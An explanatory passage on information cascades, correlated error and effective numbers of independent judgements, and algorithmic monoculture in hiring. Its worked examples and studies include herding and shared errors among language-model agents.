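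Banerjee gives the example of a hundred people choosing between two restaurants. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Ninety-nine people also have a private tip that B is better, but the one person with a tip for A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers the first person's tip. It cancels out her own, so she falls back on the 51% and goes to A as well. The third person learns nothing from the second's choice, because the second would have gone to A with either tip. The third person and everyone after reason as the second did, so all hundred end up at A, though their combined tips make it practically certain that B is better.

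### The first three agents

In Bikhchandani and colleagues' basic example, a cascade can start without even a slight initial lean toward one option. In a calendar version of it, A and B are equally likely to work, and the working procedure never changes. Every agent gets one free test that is right 70% of the time. The agents then choose in turn, tossing a coin if their evidence is evenly balanced.

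The first agent has only its own test to go on. Suppose the test favours A, so it chooses A.

If the first agent chooses A, the second agent can infer that the first agent's test favoured A. If the second agent's own test also favours A, it chooses A. If its own test favours B, the two results cancel out and it tosses a coin.

Suppose the second agent also chose A, but the third agent's test favours B. The first agent's choice is as informative as a test result for A, so it cancels out the third agent's own result. The second agent's choice is weaker evidence, because it may have come from a coin toss. If A works, the second agent would choose A with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. If B works, it would choose A with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. The odds that A works are therefore 0.85 to 0.65, or a probability of 57%, so the third agent does best by choosing A despite its own test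 result.

The third agent would have chosen A whichever option its test favoured, so the fourth agent learns nothing from that choice. The fourth agent has the same two informative choices to go on, and it also chooses A. The hundredth agent may see 99 choices for A, but if its own test favours B, the chance that A works is still 57%.

If the first two agents disagree, the second agent's test result must have contradicted the first's. The two results cancel out, so the third agent is in the same position as the first.

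### How often the whole group is wrong

The first two agents both choose the working procedure with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595, and both choose the wrong one with probability 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195. In the remaining 21% of cases they disagree, and the next two agents start again. The chance that the group eventually settles on the wrong procedure is therefore 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or about 25%. If tests are right with probability p, the general formula is

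(1 − p)(2 − p) / (2(1 − p + p²))

Adding more agents doesn't lower this figure. After the first ten agents have chosen, only about one group in 2,500 hasn't settled on a choice. In the other groups, every later agent copies the group's choice.

| Accuracy of one test | One agent alone is wrong | The group settles on the wrong choice | A majority vote of eleven independent agents is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
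| 60% | 40% | 37% | 25% |
| 70% | 30% | 25% | 8% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% | 1% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% | 0.03% |

Seeing earlier choices raises late agents' accuracy slightly, from 70% to 75%. But the group uses only the first few of its hundred test results. Eleven agents voting by their own tests would do much better than the whole sequence, provided their errors were independent.

Banerjee calls the cause a *herd externality*. An agent that joins the herd does the best it can for itself, but later agents can't learn its test result from its choice. If the third agent followed its own test when it disagreed with the first two agents' choices, it would be right only 43% of the time, but later agents would gain a new piece of evidence. This resembles the free riding of the calendar agents that left testing to others, except that here every agent has run its own test.

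If tests took effort, most agents wouldn't run them. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that agents would gather information only until a cascade starts. After that, a test could not change an agent's choice, so even one that took very little effort would be wasted.

### Cascades, conformity and outdated information

A cascade can form without conformist copiers, which give the majority extra weight whether or not the evidence justifies it. The third agent in the example follows the others because they are more likely to be right, and instructing it to resist its peers would make it wrong more often.

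Cascades also differ from conformist copying in how the number of followers matters. Conformist copiers are more likely to adopt a behaviour that 95 of a hundred agents show than one that 60 show. In a cascade, all the evidence comes from the first few choices, so later followers add none. An agent that treated 99 matching choices as 99 test results would be making an additional mistake, which cascade theory doesn't assume.

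Rogers' paradox depends on a changing world and on agents that copy to save effort. In the cascade example, nothing changes and testing takes no effort, but information is still lost because the agents' choices don't reveal it. Copying in Rogers' model leaves agents no better off at equilibrium, while agents in a cascade are right slightly more often than they would be alone.

Researchers also use "information cascade" to mean the spread of a post through a social network. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), for example, an agent decides whether to share a post based on how many of its contacts have already shared it. This kind of cascade doesn't require agents to have private evidence that they ignore.

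### What breaks a cascade

Cascades are fragile because they rest on little evidence. After two choices for A, an agent that has not yet looked at its own test should think A 75% likely to work. If the company now publishes a test result that favours B, an agent whose own test also favours B will choose B, even if such public tests are right only 57% of the time. Choices then depend on private tests again, and the group resumes learning.

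Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much public evidence would help in a sequence of 1,000 agents, with signals that are right 75% of the time. Without public evidence, 81% of groups end up in the correct cascade. An average of one public signal per thousand agents raises this to 86%, and ten raise it to 98%. But weak public evidence can do harm if it arrives before anyone has chosen, because it can make the first choices less informative. In the restaurant example, the known 51% chance stopped the second person from using her own tip.

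Fragility can also overturn a correct cascade. In another of their examples, there is a 5% chance that the right choice changes at a certain point, but the group's behaviour changes more than 9% of the time. This is because agents who suspect a change start relying on their own signals again, which are sometimes wrong.

A better-informed agent can also break a cascade. If a late agent has a test that is right 80% of the time, it will follow that test even after a long run of opposite choices, and agents who know how accurate the test is can learn from its choice. The same agent would help the group less if it chose first. Suppose the first agent's test is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%. The second agent always follows the first, and the whole group is wrong 29% of the time. If the first agent's test were right only 69% of the time, the second would rely on its own test, and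 the group would settle on the wrong choice only about 20% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that the least accurate agents should perhaps choose first, though they doubt that this order would arise by itself.

Cascades also break if agents can see the reasons for earlier choices. If every calendar agent posted its test result along with its choice, the third agent would still choose A after two results for A, but later agents would see that its own result was B. A long enough run of results for B would change the group's choice. With a hundred visible results, the last agents would almost never be wrong.

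Agents that see how well their predecessors did, but not what they chose, may fail to learn which choice is better. Danenberg and Wolitzky (2026) study this case in *Sequential Social Learning from Outcomes*. Cascades cannot last forever in their model, because outcomes keep providing evidence even when every agent makes the same choice, but learning can still stall. Suppose a shared log records only whether each booking succeeded, and 70% of agents choose the working procedure. The log shows the same success rate whether that procedure is A or B, so a newcomer cannot use it to work out which one works. This failure is more robust when private signals are accurate, because they make it harder to guess what earlier agents chose. A useful log would record the procedure next to each result.

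Cascades are hard to prove outside the model. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest the routine removal of children's tonsils as a possible case, since doctors adopted it widely without controlled studies. In England in 1938, some regions had half the national rate and others three times the national rate, and only differences in medical opinion seemed to explain the variation. But doctors also learn from the same teachers and talk to each other, which could produce similar regional differences.

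### People give their own evidence more weight

Experimenters have tested the theory by asking participants to guess in turn which of two urns coloured balls are being drawn from. Participants see their own ball and all the earlier guesses before they choose. *Self-correcting Information Cascades* (Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, 2007) found that in long sequences of guesses, cascades soon collapsed and then formed again. When a cascade reversed, it went from the wrong urn to the right one more often than the other way round.

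van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, gives a general condition for a group to get stuck on an inferior option. People must choose the option at least as often as its share of past choices. Suppose that only 15% of people would choose it if left to themselves, but 95% of the first group happen to do so. If later people go halfway between their own preference and what they see, 55% of the next group will choose it. The option's share of all choices falls, the following group sees weaker support for it, and the error gradually disappears.

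Van de Rijt reanalysed six earlier experiments and found that the inferior option became less popular over time in each. Even in the urn experiments, people gave earlier guesses too little weight for copying to sustain a mistake. As a result, they used the evidence less well than the agents in the theory, but were also less likely to perpetuate each other's mistakes.

Language models may weigh evidence differently. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) gave each of nine models a private clue and the choices of one to three advisers, all equally reliable. It then estimated how much weight the models put on each source, where 1 is the correct weight. When both sources were right 70% of the time, the models gave the clue a weight of 0.85 and the advisers about 0.71. When both were right only 55% of the time, they gave the clue 0.81 and the advisers about 1.55.

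So the models relied heavily on others when the evidence was weakest. However, each level of reliability was paired with a different story, about law, medicine or investment, which might explain some of the difference. The prompts also gave each adviser's accuracy as if the adviser had judged alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would infer that a long run of choices might be mostly copies.

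### The Music Lab

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts studied a looser kind of cascade, in which people choose according to taste. In this 2006 experiment, known as the Music Lab, 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the band and song names. Others joined one of eight "worlds" and also saw how often earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song.

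All eight worlds started from zero, so the differences between them showed how much depended on early choices. Visible counts made popular songs more popular and success harder to predict. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment that listed the songs by downloads. The best songs, judged by their popularity among people who saw no counts, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. Salganik and colleagues say this resembles information cascades but is not identical to them.

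*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, inverted the popularity ranking that participants saw. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, though songs with strong appeal eventually regained their popularity.

### The same experiment with language models

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the Music Lab with 168,480 agents running 13 language models. They generated 48 new songs, so that no model could know from training how popular a song was, and gave the agents only titles and lyrics. They assigned each agent an age, gender, country and taste in music. Each agent chose four of the 48 songs by title, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend.

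Each model had 17 separate worlds. In one, 1,440 agents chose without seeing any recommendation counts. In eight worlds with *weak influence*, 720 agents each saw how many recommendations every song had received so far, with the titles in random order. The other eight, with *strong influence*, also showed these counts but listed the titles in order of recommendations.

The researchers measured how far a world departed from independent judgement by comparing each song's share of recommendations there, p, with its share in the independent world, q. The sum of p × log(p/q) over all the songs is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the shares match. The models' average divergence was about nine times the human figure with weak influence and about four times with strong influence.

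The results varied greatly between models. With strong influence, GPT-5 came close to the human figure, while the small model Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far. In the Gemma worlds, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted the songs' later shares almost perfectly (correlation 0.998), while the songs' shares in the independent world hardly predicted them (correlation 0.118).

Models with higher scores on a general index of ability were less susceptible. The rank correlation between ability and divergence was −0.85 with strong influence and a less certain −0.55 with weak influence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest ability score of the 13 models, so newer and more capable models might herd less. Hashemi and colleagues warn that harder tasks, communication and incentives to conform could increase herding.

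They also tested whether the worlds corrected themselves, by checking whether later recommendations matched the independent ranking more closely than earlier ones. Human choices moved closer to that ranking in 15 of 16 worlds. Among the language models, the direction of change varied by model and world, and the average change with strong influence was close to zero. For a model such as GPT-5, this may partly be because its worlds had stayed fairly close to its independent choices, leaving less to correct. Correction might also have appeared in sequences longer than the 720 agents tested.

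The comparison with people is only rough. People in the Music Lab heard the songs, decided how many to try, and downloaded songs instead of recommending them. Unlike most of the models, they also tended to pick songs near the top of a list, however it was ordered. The human figure for strong influence may therefore reflect list position as well as popularity. Hashemi and colleagues say only a matched experiment with people could rule out these differences as the explanation.

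The agents also had no correct answer to find and no reward for accuracy. They had only the titles to judge songs by when choosing which lyrics to read, so following the counts may have been reasonable, especially as their task was to recommend songs to others. When agents could read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four, average divergence with strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75. Agents that can test their answers might depart less from their independent judgement, but this experiment didn't measure how much less. All the agents in a population ran the same model, and a mixed population might behave differently.

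## Correlated error: how many independent judgements a group contains

In the cascade example, eleven agents voting by their own tests did much better than a hundred choosing in sequence, provided the voters' errors were independent. The oldest jury theorem, which the French philosopher Condorcet published in 1785, explains why. It applies to majority votes between two options, one of which is correct. All voters must have the same chance of being right, above one half, and whether one voter is right must not affect the chance that another is. Among groups of odd size, a larger group is then more likely to be right than a smaller one, and the probability approaches 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of nine is right 73% of the time.

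Voting in secret does not make errors independent if the voters share evidence, as the calendar agents with the same outdated manual did. Dietrich and Spiekermann explain that if one voter is wrong, the shared evidence is more likely to be misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too.

### The effective number

To measure correlated error, score an agent 1 on each question it gets wrong and 0 on each it gets right, and let r be the correlation between two agents' scores. If both agents are wrong with probability e, then

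r = (P(both wrong) − e²) / (e(1 − e))

If two agents are each wrong on 30% of questions and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 9% of questions, and the correlation between their errors, r, is 0. If both are wrong on 23.3% of questions, r is (0.233 − 0.09)/0.21, or 0.68. If they are always wrong together, r is 1.

The *effective number* of judgements in a correlated group is the number of independent judgements that would carry as much information. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limit on this number is often very low.

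The usual formula follows from the variance of an average. Let v be the variance of one agent's score. The average of m independent scores has variance v/m. With n correlated agents, the variance of the sum consists of n variances of v each and n(n − 1) covariances of rv each, where r is the average over all pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

v(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

Setting this equal to v/m and solving for m gives the effective number:

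m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For ten agents with r = 0.68, the effective number of independent judgements is 10/7.12, or about 1.4. For a hundred, it is 1.46. As *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) notes, the variance of the average never falls below rv, however many agents are added. The effective number therefore cannot exceed 1/r, which is 1.47 here and only 10 even when r is as low as 0.1.

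### Why it does not give the accuracy of a vote

The effective number describes how much the group's average varies, but it does not determine how often a majority is right. That depends on how many agents fail at once, and r measures only how often two agents fail together.

In *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues listed every way three programs could each get six of ten questions right. In the three cases below, r is 1/6 for every pair, so the effective number is 2.25.

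| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three right | 2 questions | 3 | 4 |
| Two right | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| One right | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| None right | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority right | 80% | 60% | 40% |

In case 1, half of the errors occur one at a time, so the other two programs outvote them, and the rest occur together on only two questions. In case 3, errors always come in pairs, so the two wrong programs outvote the third. A majority of three independent programs would be right 64.8% of the time, so the correlated programs in case 1 do better. Kaniovski (2009) proved in *An invariance result for homogeneous juries with correlated votes* that, for juries of any size, there are patterns of voting in which pairwise correlation has no effect on the majority's accuracy.

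Predicting the outcome of a vote therefore requires an assumption about how the errors arise. In a model from *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), each agent's evidence is the sum of a part that all agents share and a private part, both normally distributed. If each agent is right 70% of the time and the shared part accounts for half the variance, the majority would be right only 77% of the time, even with an unlimited number of agents.

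The effective number also depends on which error one wants to reduce. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) had 32 language models judge how one sentence relates to another, on questions that many people had also answered. The panel was worth about two independent judges when the researchers counted right and wrong answers, and between 2.3 and 3.75 when they measured how well it matched the distribution of people's answers.

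### Four measures that can disagree

Researchers measure shared error in several ways, and these measures can rank the same pairs of agents differently. Suppose three agents answer ten questions with four options each, and the right answer is always A.

| Question | 1–4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | A | A | A | B | B | C | D |
| Agent Y | A | A | A | C | D | B | B |
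| Agent Z | A | B | C | B | B | A | A |

Each agent gets six questions right. The four measures give these results:

| Measure | X and Y | X and Z |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement: how often they give the same answer | 60% | 60% |
| Agreement corrected for accuracy | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Correlation of errors, r | 1 | 0.17 |
| Same wrong answer, when both are wrong | 0% | 100% |

Raw agreement is high for any two accurate agents. Two independent agents that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with the formula

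(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent agents of the same accuracy would give the same answer. Here, both would be right 36% of the time, and they would give the same wrong answer about 5% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 1/3), so they would agree 41% of the time. The observed agreement is 60%. The full measure also uses the probability that a model assigns to each option.

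X and Y are wrong on exactly the same questions but never give the same wrong answer. X and Z are both wrong on only two questions, but they give the same wrong answer each time. Which pair is worse depends on how somebody uses them. If each agent is meant to make up for the other's errors, X and Y are worse, because only six questions get a right answer from at least one of them, compared with eight for X and Z. If somebody takes agreement as a sign of truth, X and Z are worse, because they are wrong on two of the six questions where they agree, while X and Y are right whenever they agree.

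*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used the last of these measures in its survey of more than 350 models. The measure is uninformative for questions with only two possible answers, because two wrong answers always match.

### Ten copies in a prediction market

In a prediction market, traders buy shares that pay out if a particular answer is right, so the price reflects their combined confidence. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) describes such a market run with ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. Each copy started with $100 and bet on 50 questions with two possible answers. On each question, the agents traded in random order for three rounds. An agent saw the current price and bought shares in the answer it favoured if its confidence was higher than the price.

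The markets were right 67.6% of the time over five trials, and a single agent was right 70.2% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. In a separate comparison, markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents were all right between 66% and 70% of the time, with effective numbers between 1.4 and 1.5. By contrast, a majority of eleven independent agents, each right 70% of the time, would be right 92% of the time.

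Some of the correlation might have come from copying, because agents in the market could see a price that earlier traders had influenced. But Begin and colleagues also had agents from four small model families answer separately. The average r was 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Ten agents would be worth 1.4 independent ones at r = 0.68 and 2.2 at r = 0.40. So copies of a model have strongly correlated errors even without contact, and different models still share many of their errors.

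One cause seems to be *preference optimization*, a training stage in which a model learns to favour answers that people or other models have rated higher. In Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, r rose from 0.47 before one form of this training to 0.75 after it. But accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78%, so the version with more correlated errors was better to consult alone.

Making agents less accurate can raise their effective number. When the researchers increased the randomness of Llama's answers from a low setting to a very high one, r fell from 0.85 to 0.21, because the added errors were random and the agents did not share them. The effective number of ten agents rose from 1.2 to 3.4, but each agent's accuracy fell from 71% to 62%. Comparing two groups by effective number alone can be misleading because it does not measure how accurate the judgements are.

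The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test that targets common misconceptions, which may have raised the correlations. The agents also followed a fixed betting rule, whereas real traders would adapt to the market. The result shows that adding copies does not always help, but the exact figures may not apply to larger models or other questions.

### Three models and the Metaculus forecasters

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions about real events from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The questions had already been settled, and Spiro suspected that the models had seen some of the answers in training. The error was the forecast probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 without the 27% of questions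 whose answers the models had probably seen. Spiro puts the effective number at about 1.3, though the formula above gives 1.2.

These figures are weaker evidence of shared mistakes than they seem, because both models' errors are measured against the same outcome. When an event happens, every forecast below 100% is too low, and when it doesn't happen, every forecast above 0% is too high. Suppose two forecasters independently picked random numbers between 0 and 1 for questions of which half came true. Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.75. The effective number would correctly show that averaging their forecasts reduces error only slightly, but it would not show that the two had similar views.

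There is clearer evidence that the models were biased in the same direction. All three overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

Spiro also looked for signs that people had adopted the models' errors. For 179 questions that were open when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he compared the Metaculus community's forecasts before the release with those from about three months later. The forecasts had moved toward the models' answers, but also toward the actual outcomes. After adjusting for this, he found no clear influence of the models.

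With so few questions, the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the estimated one. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to copy the models, since their combined forecasts were much more accurate than any of the three. People who know less about a subject might rely on a model more.

The community's errors already resembled the models' errors before ChatGPT was released. Across five topics, the average errors of people and models were correlated at 0.87. On technology questions, for instance, both overestimated the chance of yes by about 25 percentage points, although only 16 of those questions came from before the release. The models may have learned these biases from what people had written. Similar errors are therefore not enough to show that people copied a model. After the release the correlation was −0.28, but with only five topics, this change could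 easily be due to chance.

### How much depends on the baseline

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, raise a more general objection. Any claim that models agree too much requires a baseline for how much independent models would agree, and the result can depend heavily on which baseline the researcher chooses.

Agents' errors can be correlated simply because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions are easy and agents get 90% of them right, while the other half are hard and they get 30% right, and that agents' answers are independent at each level of difficulty. Each agent is right 60% of the time overall. Two agents are both wrong on 25% of questions, compared with the 16% expected from their accuracy alone, so the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.375. A baseline that includes difficulty explains all of this correlation, leaving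 no excess agreement.

Jo and colleagues tested the effect of the baseline on two large sets of answers. They used a standard model from educational testing, in which the probability of a right answer is

Φ(aθ + d)

Here θ is a model's ability, d is how easy the question is, a is how strongly ability matters for that question, and Φ converts the result to a probability using the normal distribution. They then measured how much correlation between models this formula left unexplained.

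In HELM, a collection with 72 models and about 14,000 questions, the models' errors were strongly correlated when the baseline ignored question difficulty. When the baseline included difficulty, the excess correlation nearly vanished, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. In a second collection, with 451 mostly open-weight models from Hugging Face, some excess correlation remained, and it seemed to vary with the models' developer and family.

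The choice of models and questions also matters, because the researchers have to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own mistakes. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models from HELM, those models seemed almost uncorrelated, because questions they all got wrong counted as hard. When the researchers added other companies' models, some of which got these questions right, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. So excess agreement is hardest to detect when all the models are alike.

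More data of the same kind cannot settle the choice of baseline. Jo and colleagues prove that for any pattern of right and wrong answers, a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain all the correlation. With m models there are at most 2ᵐ combinations of right and wrong answers, and a baseline could treat each combination as its own type of question. Jo and colleagues recommend that researchers decide in advance, on theoretical grounds, what the baseline may explain, and then check whether their conclusions hold under other reasonable baselines.

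Question difficulty might explain much of the 0.40 correlation between different models in the study by Begin and colleagues. It is less likely to explain why the correlation between copies of one model was higher, at 0.68, because a question that is hard for every model should raise both figures.

### Whether the group beats its members

The objection does not refute the finding that a group's vote can be no more accurate than one member's answer. We can check this using only the right answers, without a baseline of independence. The vote's accuracy is also the same whether we attribute the errors to difficulty or to something else.

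In the example with easy and hard questions, the excess correlation is zero once the baseline includes difficulty, yet a majority of eleven agents is right only 54% of the time, compared with 60% for a single agent. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy falls toward 50%, because the majority becomes almost always right on the easy half of the questions and almost always wrong on the hard half.

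Dietrich and Spiekermann describe the general problem as a tension between Condorcet's two premises, that votes are independent and that each voter is more often right than wrong. Votes may be independent once we hold fixed everything that influences several voters, such as shared evidence. But that evidence is sometimes misleading, and voters are then more often wrong than right. If votes are independent in this conditional sense, a very large group is right about as often as circumstances favour the truth. Larger groups still do better than smaller ones if helpful circumstances are at least as common as equally misleading ones, but they do not become infallible.

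Results from real panels vary. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors (r) was 0.39, which makes the panel worth about 2.2 independent judges. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 questions, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

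However, one can identify the best model only after checking its answers. The nine models were right 67.5% of the time on average in the first test, so the panel did better than a model chosen at random. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a system for labelling products in online shops, a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts did better than any of its members. Its average r was 0.36 and its effective number about 2.6, both close to the figures for Kohli's panel. One should therefore test whether a panel beats its best member on the kind of question it will face.

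Kohli also tested how much of the models' shared error could be explained by question difficulty. If the nine models' errors had been independent, the majority should have been right about 94% of the time, 22 points more than it was. Allowing for three levels of difficulty explained only 7% of this shortfall, and ten levels explained 13.5%. The apparent conflict with the HELM result may arise because Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about a question, while Jo and colleagues estimated it from the models' own mistakes. These measures can differ because every model can get a question wrong even when people find it easy.

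The baseline does matter for deciding what to do about shared errors. If a question is hard for any agent because the evidence is poor, replacing some of the models will not help much. If it is hard only for models with similar training, a model trained differently might get it right. Testing only similar models will not show which is the case.

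## Algorithmic monoculture: many decision-makers using one model

*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models that make similar errors. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy every field planted with the same variety of crop.

Decision-makers in a monoculture make the same errors because they use the same model. They don't need to copy each other, or even see each other's decisions. If ten employers screen applicants with the same software, without knowing that they share it, all ten will turn down an applicant whom the software wrongly scores as unqualified.

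Researchers have mostly studied monoculture in hiring. They worry that firms might hire worse people overall, and that some applicants might face rejection everywhere.

### How a better ranking can lead to worse hires

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that two firms can each gain by adopting a more accurate ranking of candidates and still hire worse people between them. Their argument has five premises:

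1. A candidate would be worth the same to either firm, but the firms see only rankings that contain errors.
2. The firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Each takes the highest candidate in its ranking who is still available.
3. A firm can use its own evaluator's ranking or buy one from a vendor. The vendor's ranking is more accurate, but it is identical for both firms, while the firms' own rankings are independent.
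4. When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in either ranking is better on average than the second choice in that ranking.
5. The firm that hires second does better if the first firm used a less accurate ranking, because a strong candidate is then more likely to be left.

However accurate the two firms' own rankings are, a vendor's ranking can then be more accurate and still lower the total value of their hires when both firms use it. Each firm nevertheless gains by adopting that ranking, whatever the other does.

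The proof concerns a firm whose rival already uses the vendor's ranking. If that ranking were only as accurate as the firm's own, the firm would do better to keep its own. When the firm hires second, the rival has already taken the vendor's first choice, so the vendor can offer only its second, while the firm's own ranking is independent. If the vendor's ranking were almost perfect, the firm would adopt it. At some accuracy in between, the firm is indifferent.

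At that point, if its rival uses the vendor's ranking, a firm earns the same whether it adopts that ranking or keeps its own. The firm would earn more if both used their own evaluators, because the rival would then be a weaker competitor. So both firms would be better off if neither used the vendor. If the vendor's ranking is very slightly better, each firm earns strictly more by adopting it, but both still earn less than if neither had.

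Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess' paradox, in which opening a new road can make everyone's journey slower. Rogers' paradox also starts from choices that are sensible for each agent, but in that case the agents' information becomes outdated, whereas firms that use the same model lose a second opinion.

### A worked example

Suppose two firms choose from three candidates. Ana is worth 10 points to a firm, Ben 5 and Cleo nothing. In the *Mallows model* of noisy rankings, the probability of a ranking depends only on d, the number of pairs it puts in the wrong order. Here, each ranking has a weight of 0.5^d, and its probability is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

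| Ranking | Pairs out of order (d) | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Cleo | 0 | 1 | 38.1% |
| Ben, Ana, Cleo | 1 | 0.5 | 19.0% |
| Ana, Cleo, Ben | 1 | 0.5 | 19.0% |
| Ben, Cleo, Ana | 2 | 0.25 | 9.5% |
| Cleo, Ana, Ben | 2 | 0.25 | 9.5% |
| Cleo, Ben, Ana | 3 | 0.125 | 4.8% |

If both firms use one shared ranking, they hire its top two candidates. Neither firm hires Ana when she is ranked last, which happens 14.3% of the time.

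If each firm has its own ranking, Ana goes unhired only if both firms choose someone else. The first firm hires Ben 28.6% of the time, and the second firm then prefers Cleo to Ana with probability 23.8%. The first firm hires Cleo 14.3% of the time, and the second then prefers Ben to Ana with probability 33.3%. Ana therefore goes unhired 0.286 × 0.238 + 0.143 × 0.333 of the time, or 11.6%. All the rankings are equally accurate, so the difference from a shared ranking comes entirely from the second firm ranking the candidates separately.

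If the vendor's ranking is slightly better, with 0.48 in place of 0.5, and both firms use it, Ana still goes unhired 13.5% of the time. But the firms would not both adopt this ranking, because a firm whose rival uses it does better using its own ranking. At 0.46 they would both adopt it, and Ana would go unhired 12.7% of the time. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire at 0.46.

| Rankings used | Value of each firm's hire |
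|---|---|
| Both use their own | 6.21 each |
| One uses the vendor's, the other its own | 6.38 with the vendor's, 6.14 with its own |
| Both use the vendor's | 6.18 each |

If the rival uses its own ranking, a firm gets 6.38 by switching to the vendor and 6.21 by keeping its own ranking. If the rival uses the vendor, the firm gets 6.18 by switching and 6.14 by not switching. Both firms therefore switch, and each ends up slightly worse off, with 6.18 instead of 6.21. The total would be highest if only one firm used the vendor, but the other would then gain by switching too.

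### How large the loss can be

The loss in this example is less than half a percent. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are also small. In one, the total value of the hires is about 4% lower than if both firms had used their own evaluators. In another, with three firms and four candidates, the average value of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551.

The result also depends on the kind of error in the rankings. The Mallows model always satisfies the fourth and fifth premises, but other models may not. The Plackett–Luce model builds a ranking by drawing candidates one at a time, with probabilities that depend only on who is left. A shared ranking's second choice is then as good as the top remaining candidate in an independent ranking, so sharing makes no difference. In a simulation with 15 candidates and a different kind of error, a firm did better with the same ranking as its rival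 than with an independent one of equal accuracy.

Kleinberg and Raghavan left open how large the loss could be. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) bounded it in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, for any number of firms and any mixture of shared and private rankings. At equilibrium, the hires are worth at least half as much as those made under the best possible choice of rankings, and no better general guarantee exists.

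This holds if no candidate has a negative value and every source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. The guarantee weakens as sources become systematically biased, and the loss can be arbitrarily large if the bias is unlimited. The guarantee is therefore weakest for a vendor whose model consistently undervalues some good candidates.

### Rejected everywhere

A shared model can also cause *systemic exclusion*, in which every decision-maker a person approaches rejects them. Suppose each of ten employers wrongly rejects a fifth of suitable applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all ten will reject about one suitable applicant in ten million. If they all run the same model on the same application, all ten will reject one in five. Each employer has the same error rate in both cases, so auditing them one at a time would not reveal the difference.

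*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines the records of pymetrics, a company that screens applicants by how they play online games. The records cover about 3.4 million applicants and 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. On average, the company's models recommended against 42% of applications. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten, which is more than chance would explain.

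In a simulation of people applying more widely, each applicant had to send 25 applications to bring the share rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. By contrast, in an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large US firms, the rate of rejection everywhere closely matched what independent decisions would produce.

The records don't show how many of these rejections were mistakes, since some people may have suited none of the jobs they chose. But every applicant would have passed at least one of the company's models. The company also reused each applicant's results for up to 330 days, so one bad session could count against someone at several employers, even if each used a different model.

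### Why monoculture may help applicants on average

Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, object that firms will fill their openings whether or not they share an algorithm. If 1,000 people compete for 500 openings, 500 go without a job in either case, and monoculture only changes which people those are.

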